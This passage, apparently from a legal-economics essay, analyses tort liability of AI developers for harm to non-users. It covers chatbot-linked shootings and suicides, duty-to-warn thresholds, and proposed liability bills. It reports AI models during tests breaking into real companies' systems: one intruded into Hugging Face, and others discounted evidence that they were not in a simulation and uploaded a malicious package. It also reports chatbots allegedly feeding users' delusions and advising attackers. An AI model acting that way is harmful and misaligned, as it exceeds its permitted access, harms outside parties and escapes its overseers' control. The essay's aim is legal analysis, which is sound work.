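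Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence and robotics as fields where suppliers could withdraw in the same way. A large supplier of a general-purpose input may withhold it from the riskiest uses when harm is hard to predict and the small companies it sells to could go bankrupt. A frontier developer might, for example, refuse to supply its model to medical start-ups. The comparison is weaker where the developer, unlike DuPont, can test the model for the customer's use and monitor it afterward.

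### Effects on care, scale and survival

| Study | Change in liability | Care | Scale | Who stays in business | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helland and Tabarrok | Removed for older aircraft | Owners took more precautions; accidents fell 11% | Fewer aircraft in use, less night flying | Manufacturers returned | Customers |
| Nelson and Drews | Rising costs for manufacturers | Older fleet; accident rate up 25–35% | Sales of new aircraft fell 90% | Not measured | Customers |
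| Boomhower | Harder to escape through bankruptcy | Small companies' violations fell by a third | Small companies' output fell 5% | Many small companies left | Mostly strangers |
| Armitage and colleagues | Wells passed to companies less able to pay | Wells less likely to be plugged | Output about the same | Small companies took over weak wells | Mostly strangers |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Capped for nuclear operators | Not measured | Subsidy estimated, effect not measured | Not measured | Strangers |
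| No-fault studies | Removed for minor road injuries | Road deaths rose or did not change | Not separated from care | Not applicable | Strangers |
| Viscusi and Moore | Higher insurance costs | Not measured | More research spending | Not measured | Mostly customers |
| Galasso and Luo | Raised for implant suppliers | Not measured | Implant patents fell 36% | Suppliers withdrew | Implant makers' customers |

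Only the Texas study measures care, scale and exit together for harm that fell mainly on strangers. Small companies' output fell by 5% and their violations per lease by about 33%. If their number of leases fell in line with their output, total violations fell by about 36%, and the smaller scale accounts for less than a tenth of that drop. On that assumption, scale mattered less in Texas than in the drone example, where it accounted for about a quarter of the extra harm under a no-duty rule. The rest of the improvement came partly from companies that became more careful and partly from careless companies that left. The drone example has only one firm, so it cannot show the effect of companies leaving.

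## Lawsuits, incidents and bills about harm to non-users of AI

Nobody has gathered figures on AI companies comparable to the Texas well records. But a growing number of lawsuits have been filed, many against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits against OpenAI in early September over deaths, injuries and psychological harm among users or people around them. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* attributes 37 claims to a single attack in Canada. Well over half of the suits therefore came from people hurt by somebody else's use of the chatbot.

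### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on when and where to attack and which gun and ammunition to use (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and the company denied wrongdoing. A survivor filed a second federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026).

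In September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. These arguments would give developers different incentives. If OpenAI won only because it could not have known, a company with clear evidence of a plan could still be liable, but if it won because it had no duty, even a company that had read the plan and ignored it would win.

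Joshi alleges that ChatGPT not only failed to pass Ikner's conversations to a human reviewer but also strengthened his fixation on a mass shooting. She argues that OpenAI owed a duty to anyone it could foresee being harmed, and that its founding commitment to protect humanity created a further duty to the public. Florida law gives her some support because the state's highest court held in 1992 that people owe a duty when their activity foreseeably creates a general risk to others.

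Under Cardozo's distinction in the hydrant case, failing to call the police looks like withholding a benefit, but answering a gunman's questions does not. A court could therefore rule that OpenAI had no duty to warn and still let a jury hear the claim about ChatGPT's design. That ruling would remove only the incentive to warn. But if a court ruled that developers owe nothing to people whom users attack, damages for negligence would give developers no reason to adopt any safeguard that protects only non-users.

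OpenAI's free-speech defense could affect even more people. In October, a widow suing over the shooting told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her claims, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts treated a chatbot's answers as fully protected speech, users as well as non-users would lose their claims, and the protected share for harm done through words could fall almost to zero.

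### A user and his mother

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His own estate sued in federal court 18 days later. The cases differ mainly in that Adams, unlike her son, did not use the chatbot. Both estates make the same legal claims, including negligent design and strict liability for a defective product, according to Courthouse News.

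No reported ruling in either case decides whether OpenAI owed a duty. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the son's federal case while the mother's state case went ahead. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one, Daily Journal (2026) reported. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reason, which was that whether the model encouraged harm to others was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm.

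Seeborg was deciding a procedural question, but his distinction matters for the protected share. Like precautions against a blackout, some chatbot safeguards protect both customers and outsiders. If a single safeguard would have prevented both deaths, and only the son's estate could sue, OpenAI would still face about half of the loss. It would then have reason to pay for the safeguard if it cost less than half of the harm it prevented. Other safeguards protect only one group. Showing a suicidal user a crisis line number might have helped Soelberg, but it would have done little for his mother. A no-duty rule that excluded her would remove the whole liability incentive for a safeguard that could have saved only her.

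The estates' product claims might survive such a rule, because strict liability for a defective product does not depend on whether the maker took reasonable care. In that case, the rule would do less damage than it does in the model. But courts first have to accept that a chatbot is a product.

Some later claims resemble the one brought by Adams's estate. In November 2026, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported on a suit whose plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

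### The account that OpenAI had already banned

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Dupré puts the number of wounded at 27.

In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team flagged her conversations about gun violence. The company closed her account, but she opened another. OpenAI has admitted that it banned her and that the conversations were concerning (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Dupré cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that managers debated warning the police and decided against it. British Columbia, which sued in September, alleges that managers rejected their own staff's recommendation to warn the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins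 In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). No court has yet found that a warning would have prevented the attack, or that OpenAI was negligent.

In the motions that Weichel describes, OpenAI argued that the victims should sue in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and whose laws on policing, firearms and mental health are at stake. It did not deny having a duty. OpenAI might owe less in British Columbia, because Canada's Supreme Court has limited damages for pain and suffering since 1978, so the choice of court could affect its incentives. In the model, a cut in damages works like a cut in the protected share.

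The province's claim differs from those of the bereaved families because its losses are purely financial. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes a report in *The Guardian*, lists the cost of a replacement school and of mental health care. The province lost this money because other people were hurt, so the rule against recovering pure economic loss may bar its claim, even if a court decides that OpenAI owed a duty to the children. If so, OpenAI would have no reason to take these costs into account, though they are real.

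### How far a duty to warn might reach

A serious drawback of basing a duty on what a company actually knew is that it would discourage monitoring. OpenAI looks culpable in the Tumbler Ridge cases because of its monitoring, and a company that never looked at violent conversations could truthfully say it didn't know about them. Groban had a similar worry about drug companies' early studies.

California's rule for therapists partly removes the incentive to avoid learning about a danger, because it also covers dangers a therapist should have known about. As Lawfare explains, a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect "reasonably identifiable victims." The rule comes from a case in which a patient named Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff after clinicians had learned of his threats.

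But limiting the duty to identifiable victims would exclude many of the people in these lawsuits. Adams might qualify if her son's conversations made clear that he feared her, but students who happened to be on campus during a shooting probably would not. The duty would therefore protect victims of mass shootings least, although a single warning might save many of them.

A hypothetical example shows why a court might still want some limit. Suppose that an attack does $100 million of harm, and that a report to the police would prevent one attack in four. Each report costs the company $500 in staff time. It costs other people $4,500, mostly in police time and the distress of users who never meant any harm. If the chance that a particular user will attack is p, a report is worth making when

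p × 25,000,000 > 5,000,

which means when p is above one in 5,000. A company that had to pay for every attack it could have prevented would compare the same benefit with only its own $500, and report anyone whose chance was above one in 50,000. With no duty, it would save $500 by reporting nobody.

Negligence could produce the right result here if courts set the reporting threshold at a one in 5,000 chance of attack, because the company would not be liable for failing to report less dangerous users. But a jury sees only the user who did attack, and a company that expects jurors to judge with hindsight will report too many people. That is a reason to define the duty carefully, perhaps by limiting it to specific threats, but not to remove it.

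A company can also cut off a dangerous user. Reason (2026) describes a woman's allegation that OpenAI let her stalker keep using ChatGPT after she had given the company detailed notice. She argues that OpenAI owed "foreseeable victims" reasonable care in deciding whether to provide, restore or continue access. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer says it had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs. The order protected her while the case continued but did not settle whether OpenAI had owed her a duty.

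Her theory fits Hay and Spier's analysis unusually well. Liability backfired in their example because the manufacturer could not tell its one dangerous customer from the 99 harmless ones. A chatbot company can read what its customers write. If it could identify the dangerous customer and refuse to serve him, it would not have to raise the price for everybody, and the total gain per 100 customers would be $296.01 instead of one cent. A duty to control access would then reduce the activity of people likely to do harm and barely affect anyone else's. This depends on a ban keeping the dangerous customer out, and Van Rootselaar had a second account.

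### When the victim is the user

Suits by users and their families differ because the company chose to deal with the person who was harmed. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The companies argued that they had no special relationship with him that would create a duty to prevent his suicide.

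In May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She agreed that the companies had no physical custody of the boy, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide. But she held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty because the companies had foreseeably created a risk they could control by releasing the app to the public. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech.

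The ruling decided only whether the allegations were enough for the case to continue, so it did not establish that the companies were careless or that the chatbot caused the death. But the judge applied the Florida rule that Joshi also relies on, and that rule is not limited to customers. Another judge in the same state need not follow the decision, and might see a user's deliberate shooting as a separate cause for which the developer is not responsible.

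### Break-ins during tests

The lawsuits so far have mostly involved something a customer did. In the summer of 2026, AI models harmed outsiders without any customer being involved. OpenAI was testing an advanced model with few safeguards when the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed break-ins at several other services. The data reportedly taken were fairly harmless answers to a test of hacking skill.

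Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four cases of its own. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 after the disclosure, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported.

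If the victims of such break-ins sued for negligence, much would depend on what kind of loss they had suffered.

| Kind of loss | Example | Can the victim usually recover for negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | An attack ruins a machine | Yes |
| Cost of response | Staff investigate a break-in, change passwords and remove malicious software | Doubtful, unless the attack also damaged property |
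| Other pure economic loss | A service loses sales while it is offline, or stolen answers lose their value | Usually not |

The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere seem to have caused mainly the second kind of loss. A court could treat altered files as damaged property, but that would be harder if a model only copied them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets hacking victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in, but it targets intentional access and expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. A developer that carelessly let a model escape would therefore have a strong defense against a claim under the Act.

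Suppose that running a test on a properly isolated network costs an extra $2,000 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.1%. A break-in costs its victim $500,000, so isolation prevents $4,500 of expected harm and is reasonable care. If the victim can recover only property damage, and that is 5% of the loss, a developer that skips isolation expects to pay $250 in damages. Customers have little reason to demand isolation. The developer's strongest reasons to isolate the test would be to avoid embarrassment and trouble with regulators or the police.

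Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI like dynamite and hold both the company hosting a model and the model's user strictly liable. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for risks of injury and property damage, not data theft or financial loss. Replacing negligence with strict liability would therefore do little for a victim like Hugging Face unless courts also extended it to such losses.

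Strict liability would also make developers pay for the harm from every test that went wrong, however carefully they ran it. Tests put outsiders at risk, but they are also how developers find dangerous abilities before release. In the example, each test leaves $500 of expected harm even with isolation. Developers might test less if they had to pay for that harm, and the people who would have benefited from a safer model have no way to pay them to continue. Hylton's argument for lighter liability is therefore more convincing for testing than for selling the finished product. But it supports a negligence rule for testing rather than a no-duty rule, because isolation costs much less than the harm it prevents.

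### States as plaintiffs

State governments can sue without showing that a developer owed a duty to a particular victim. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, chiefly for making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous AI agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A no-duty rule in negligence would probably not affect most of these claims. But a suit over false advertising mainly protects people who relied on the advertisements, and a company could respond by promising less.

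Florida's attorney general has asked for a much stronger remedy, an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models. Bonifacic (2026) reported the request in September, after the state had sued the company over harms that allegedly included the university shooting. Such an order would stop one kind of activity entirely, as Hylton's property rule does, instead of making the company weigh harm against benefit. In the original drone example, flying under negligence causes 68 of harm but still produces 76.5 of welfare after subtracting that harm, so a ban would prevent the harm but reduce welfare by 76.5. A ban makes sense only if development does more harm than good at every scale the company would otherwise choose, or if a temporary halt gives the company time to become safer.

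### Proposals that widen liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable if the model causes a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not need to have been customers or to prove a defect. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to businesses that build on their models.

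The bill would add liability for catastrophes and leave existing negligence and product claims in place, including those for smaller harms. The claims of Adams's estate and the Florida State University victims would fall far below its thresholds. A $1 billion fraud by an AI system might not meet them either, because the victims would have lost money rather than property. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even though it could no longer monitor users.

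Because the bill would count harm "per event or over any 12-month period", it could affect scale unevenly. Suppose misuse of a model causes two deaths a year per million users, a court would award $10 million for each death, and the bill adds separate deaths together. A developer with 49 million users would owe nothing under the bill for 98 deaths, but with 50 million users it would owe $1 billion for 100 deaths. Each further million users would add $20 million, equal to the added harm. Strict liability would thus give the right incentive to a developer above the threshold and none to a developer well below it. A developer just below it would have a strong reason not to grow, as Gilo and Guttel's factory did under negligence.

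Rhode Island's bill S0358, which was pending when AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) appeared, has no such threshold. It would make even careful developers pay for injuries to non-users whenever the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. This is close to Polinsky and Shavell's proposal to make firms pay for harm to third parties and rely on the market to protect customers. Under the bill, developers would have a reason to make such conduct less likely and to limit the number of occasions for it. They would still ignore harm that even a careful human in the AI's place might have caused.

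The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft in Congress. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would fit the break-ins much better than the shootings, in which a person intended the harm. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would act on scale directly, without waiting for a court to award damages. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

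The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its maker without proving carelessness, even if they neither bought nor used it. Courts can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose evidence. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover pure economic loss, and companies cannot claim, so it would not help a European company in Hugging Face's position.

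The directive also falls short of full strict liability, since victims must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A chatbot that meets this standard can still do harm, and its maker would not pay for that harm however many people used it. The directive therefore mainly affects how much care makers take. It also has some effect on scale, because defects that careful testing misses cost the maker more when a product has more users.

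### Proposals that shield developers

Other lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. According to AI Frontiers, California's proposed SB 813 would protect developers from liability claims if they comply with standards set by outside bodies. Unlike an ordinary no-duty rule, this protection would require developers to take precautions. Those precautions would also protect non-users, to an extent that depends on the standards.

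In the drone example, a standard that required full maintenance would lead the firm to fly 17 units, just as negligence does. If the standard required only a basic check, which costs 1 per unit and cuts expected harm from 10 to 8, the firm would do the check, skip the rest and fly 19 units. Total harm would be 152 instead of 68, and welfare would fall from 76.5 to 28.5. The weak standard makes flying both cheaper and more dangerous. The shield would prevent a jury from asking why the firm did no more than the check. An out-of-date standard would have the same effect, a particular danger in a field where models gain new abilities within months.

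In 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but the Senate removed it. The moratorium could have blocked new laws like Rhode Island's while allowing most ordinary negligence claims, so courts would still have decided to whom developers owed a duty.

| Proposal or law | Whose claims it affects | Care | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
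| Future of Life Institute's bill | Allows claims by anyone harmed in a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, above the threshold |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Allows claims by injured non-users | Yes | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Allows claims by third parties harmed by unintended actions | Yes | Yes, partly through limits on speed |
| EU directive | Allows claims by individuals harmed by a defect | Yes | Partly |
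| California SB 813 | Blocks claims against developers that meet a standard | Up to the standard | No |

A developer that is liable to everyone it harms still cannot pay more than it has. The institute's lowest figure for property damage is $1 billion, and the catastrophes it fears could cost far more. According to its summary, the bill makes all the developers of a model jointly liable, which helps victims if one of the developers is rich. The summary lists no requirement to carry insurance or post a bond. A small company that released a dangerous model would respond to liability much as the smallest Texas drillers did before 2002, whatever the statute allowed its victims to claim.

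## The dispute over AI's scale and speed

A drone firm's activity level is the number of flights it makes, but a frontier developer's depends on whether it trains a more capable model, when it releases the model, how many people and automated agents can use it, whether it publishes the weights, and how much it uses the model internally. Each of these choices can put more people at risk even when the developer takes every precaution it knows about.

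Developers' internal use of their AI models is the use outsiders see least. According to Ramakrishnan, developers use their strongest models in-house mainly to improve and automate their own AI research, and also to test and monitor other models. He thinks some developers might eventually use their models to make money directly, for instance by trading on financial markets.

| Choice | What more activity means | Could a negligence court review it as a matter of care? |
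|---|---|---|
| Training | Building a more capable model | Perhaps, if the model did harm during training or testing |
| Release date | Releasing before better safeguards exist | Yes, by asking whether the company should have waited |
| Users and agents | Serving 50 million people instead of 5 million | Rarely |
| Open or closed weights | Letting anyone download the model | Yes, by comparing open release with controlled access |
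| Internal use | Running more copies on the company's own research | Yes for security and supervision, rarely for the number of copies |

A court can decide that a company should have released a model later or not at all. It can hardly decide that 50 million users were too many, because an injured person could not show that the user who harmed her was one of the excess users. The truck driver's extra miles raised the same problem.

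### Harm that no known precaution would prevent

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to judge AI developers only by their precautions, as they judge drivers. Courts would check whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all when nobody fully understands how to control it.

In his 2024 article, Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a new model, and someone then bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

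The gap is widest for behavior that no one expected. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil describes dangerous behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent". If no known precaution would have stopped the behavior, the plaintiff cannot name one that the developer failed to take. Weil therefore wants strict liability for frontier development.

Suppose a developer has fitted every known safeguard to a new model and can afford to pay for any harm the model does. If the developer releases the model now, there is a 2% chance of $10 billion of harm, an expected loss of $200 million. If it waits six months for better safeguards, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected loss to $50 million. Waiting would cost the developer $120 million in profit. It should still wait, because waiting would prevent $150 million of expected harm, which is more than the lost profit.

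Under strict liability, the company would wait, because releasing now would cost it $200 million in expected damages, while waiting would cost $170 million in lost profit and damages together. Under negligence as Weil understands it, the company would owe nothing either way, so it would release the model at once.

Weil argues that strict liability would slow AI down only when the expected damages came close to the benefits. If delaying a model's release would cost a company $160 million in profit and prevent less harm than that, the company would release the model immediately and accept the risk of paying damages, which would also be the right decision.

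He concedes that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. He would have courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident reveals the danger of a much larger one. His example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial. If 1,000 such warnings occurred for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest loss a company could insure, but only ten times that loss if there were ten warnings.

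### Release as a question of care

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. On this view, waiting is a precaution like any other, and a court can apply the Hand test to it. In the example, waiting costs $120 million and prevents $150 million of harm, so the early release is negligent. The developer would face $200 million in expected damages for releasing now and none if it waited, so it would wait. A negligence rule would then lead to the same release date as strict liability.

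Courts have occasionally judged whether a defendant should have acted at all, as in the Redux case, but they ignore the truck driver's choice of route. Ramakrishnan attributes the difference to social norms. People accept the risks of ordinary driving, including some trips that would be hard to justify, but they do not think unpredictable dangers excuse a company for releasing a dangerous system. Under California's standard instruction, jurors ask how a reasonably careful person would have acted, without separating care from activity as economists do. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who told jurors it had no way to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages.

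He also looked for an AI developer that had answered a complaint about its model's dangerous behavior by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, but found none. Each company said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

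This is weak evidence against Weil. Most of the early cases concern chatbots that encouraged suicide or delusions, a danger developers already knew about and could partly prevent. A company can also make the defense Weil expects by proving that it took every standard precaution, without having to say that the harm was unavoidable. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Garcia case and four others like it, so those cases will not show how a jury responds.

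Ramakrishnan's reply is also more convincing about the decision to release a model than about the scale of its use. Once a court accepts that a release was reasonable, the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm, whether ten million or a hundred million people use the model.

### Benefits the developer is not paid for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it ignores external benefits. Suppose the earlier release in the example would also give the public $60 million of benefits that nobody pays the developer for. Waiting would then cost society $180 million and prevent only $150 million of harm, so the developer should release the model at once. Under strict liability it would still wait, because its own costs and benefits have not changed. A negligence court could count the public's benefit and find the early release reasonable. This applies Hylton's argument about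 external benefits to a release date.

The same problem affects how the model behaves. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. A developer that expected to pay would train the model to refuse too many harmless requests, such as questions about safe doses of a common medicine. It might also stop serving the public and sell only to businesses, since consumers with mental health problems bring more lawsuits.

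Shavell and Weil would pay developers for such benefits. In the example, a $60 million payment for early release would make the company choose correctly under strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not affect how the model handles a particular request. Only a subsidy tied to specific abilities would, and he doubts that a legislature would create one or could run it well. This is a serious practical objection, but negligence has the same difficulty, because a jury would have to estimate the same benefits after an accident, with the injured person in the courtroom. If the jury ignored those benefits, developers would be as cautious as under strict liability.

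Weil could instead limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan sees no clear place to draw the line, because attacking a power grid without human help, finding flaws in sophisticated code and finding flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much harm each is likely to lead to. Drawing one would mean deciding how much risk is too much, which negligence law already requires. Courts have also generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

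Strict liability could also push developers toward open weights. When a model runs on the company's servers, records of its use can help victims prove that an attacker relied on it, which would be much harder if anyone could download the model. Suppose that either kind of release does $100 million of expected harm, and that victims can trace 80% of it to a model on the company's servers but only 10% to a downloaded one. Under strict liability, publishing the weights cuts expected damages from $80 million to $10 million. Under negligence, a company that keeps the model on its servers and monitors it properly owes nothing, while one that publishes the weights without good reason expects to pay $10 million. Negligence therefore discourages unjustified open release, but only weakly, since a company that would gain more than $10 million from it would still choose it.

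### Wider duties and proof by malfunction

Ramakrishnan accepts that current negligence law would leave many victims of AI without a claim, because developers usually owe no duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm. Besides the sales agent that defrauds a customer, he describes a chatbot whose sexualized conversations cause a child severe distress, and a shop's security agent that locks in an innocent shopper.

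He proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose conduct would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. A broader duty would make people liable for too much. If developers owed a general duty to avoid emotional harm, they might have to pay users who grieved when the company retired a favorite model. A general duty to avoid enabling fraud would expose a coding teacher to liability if a pupil turned to crime.

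He gives several grounds for the new duty. Many developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and governments may have held off regulating partly because of those promises. The developer also made the agent, whereas an employer only hires one. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud against an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was likely to commit fraud.

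Ramakrishnan would consider going further, to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where an intruding model causes no damage but the victim spends heavily on the response. In the earlier testing example, isolating the network cost $2,000, and a developer that skipped it expected to pay only $250 in damages. If victims could also recover the cost of their response, and that cost made up half of their loss, the developer would expect to pay $2,750, so isolating the network would be cheaper.

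Ramakrishnan's other proposal would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, without further proof of carelessness. Such proof is hard to get because an injured person often cannot see how a developer tested its model, and many of the experts who could explain it have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access. A model might malfunction by doing something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or by violating a clear expectation of safety. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Courts already infer negligence in a similar way when an accident is of a kind that negligence usually causes.

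*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) criticizes the malfunction test, which treats any departure from what the manufacturer intended as a malfunction. A filter for harmful content is meant to stop all of it, so every failure counts as a malfunction, however well the company designed the filter. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Ramakrishnan's version of the test is less open to this objection, because it does not depend on the developer's own aims and lets a careful developer persuade the jury.

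Juries would still sometimes find careful developers liable, which would act as a mild tax on scale. If juries made a careful drone firm pay for 30% of its residual harm, its cost per unit would rise from 3 to 4.2. It would fly 15.8 units instead of 17, and welfare would rise from 76.5 to about 80.6. But if each unit had external benefits of 8, the same tax would lower welfare, because the firm would fly too little even without it.

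### A defense of negligence that needs a duty

Ramakrishnan's case for negligence is mostly about breach, which a court considers only if the developer owed a duty. If a court ruled that developers owe no duty to non-users, it would not consider whether the company should have waited before release, and proof that the model had malfunctioned would not help the plaintiff.

In the release example, suppose that 80% of the expected harm falls on non-users. If the developer owes them no duty, it expects to pay at most $40 million in damages for releasing the model now. Waiting would cost it $120 million, so it releases the model. The threat of damages could make it wait only if it owed a duty to people who bear more than 60% of the expected harm.

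The effect would be greatest for internal use. Almost everyone an internal model might harm outside the company is a non-user, so the protected share would be close to zero. Customers would not make up for this, because the company is not selling them the model. Product liability might not apply either, since it usually requires a commercial sale or distribution.

Ramakrishnan opposes such a rule and calls the view that developers should never be liable for enabling misuse indefensible. But he counts no-duty rulings among the tools that make negligence law flexible, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early by finding either no duty or no breach. A no-duty ruling also protects more careless developers in later cases, while a no-breach ruling leaves them open to liability.

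Strict liability would survive a no-duty ruling because it does not depend on a duty of reasonable care. This is an advantage of Weil's approach even if Ramakrishnan is right that courts can treat release as a matter of care. But a statute could bar strict liability claims as well as negligence claims. Weil's punitive damages also depend on the victims of small accidents being able to sue. If a no-duty rule excluded those victims and strict liability did not apply, courts would never hear about the warnings in their cases.

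Other scholars would use a mixture of rules. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation should each govern different uses of AI or different kinds of harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal compensation scheme for some uses, modeled on workers' compensation, that would replace state tort claims with set benefits. For harms the scheme covered, courts would not need to decide whether the developer owed a duty. The size of the set benefits would then serve the same function as the protected share.

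### When a company launches a risky product

Economists have modeled the timing of a launch in most detail for self-driving cars. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, study a single company that can develop such a car while its customers continue to buy ordinary ones. The company spends x a year on safety, and its stock of safety knowledge, S, loses 7% of its value each year:

S′ = x − 0.07S.

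Accidents per car per year fall as knowledge grows:

accident rate = 0.12 / (0.05 + S).

Ordinary cars have an accident rate of 0.074, and an accident does about $39,200 of damage. The company pays a share of the damage from its cars' accidents, and owners bear only part of the rest because of insurance and limited wealth. The prices and accident figures come mainly from the American car market. Other figures, including the cost of safety research, are assumptions chosen to give plausible launch dates.

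| Liability rule | Early safety spending | Launch | Long-run safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with the company's share rising to 29% | Falls | Later | Improves |
| Strict, with a share above 29% | None | Never | No car to measure |
| Negligence, with a moderate standard | Rises | Later than without liability | Same as without liability |

Strict liability lowers early spending because the company expects to sell fewer cars and to sell them later. For the first eight years, safety knowledge is highest with no liability, and the strictest rule that still allows a launch takes twenty years to overtake the others. Total welfare falls as the company's share under strict liability rises, so the best share is zero.

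Negligence does better because reaching the required standard frees the company from liability, which gives it a reason to get there quickly. The best standard in the model corresponds to an accident rate of about 0.085, or 15% above the rate for ordinary cars. For some buyers, the new car's value outweighs the slightly higher risk, and a stricter standard would make them wait. A government rule that bans sales until the car reaches a minimum level of safety has much the same effect.

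These results support Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence over strict liability, but they do not support a no-duty rule for non-users. In the model, the company invests in safety without liability because buyers bear some of the accident losses and avoid dangerous cars. A person who uses AI to write malicious code bears none of the damage unless he is caught. The model also leaves out rivals that might launch first and accidents large enough to bankrupt the company.

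In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may prove harmful, when people learn more about the danger over time. In their model, adoption should be gradual and usually accelerate. Companies adopt too fast if they do not bear all the damage. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

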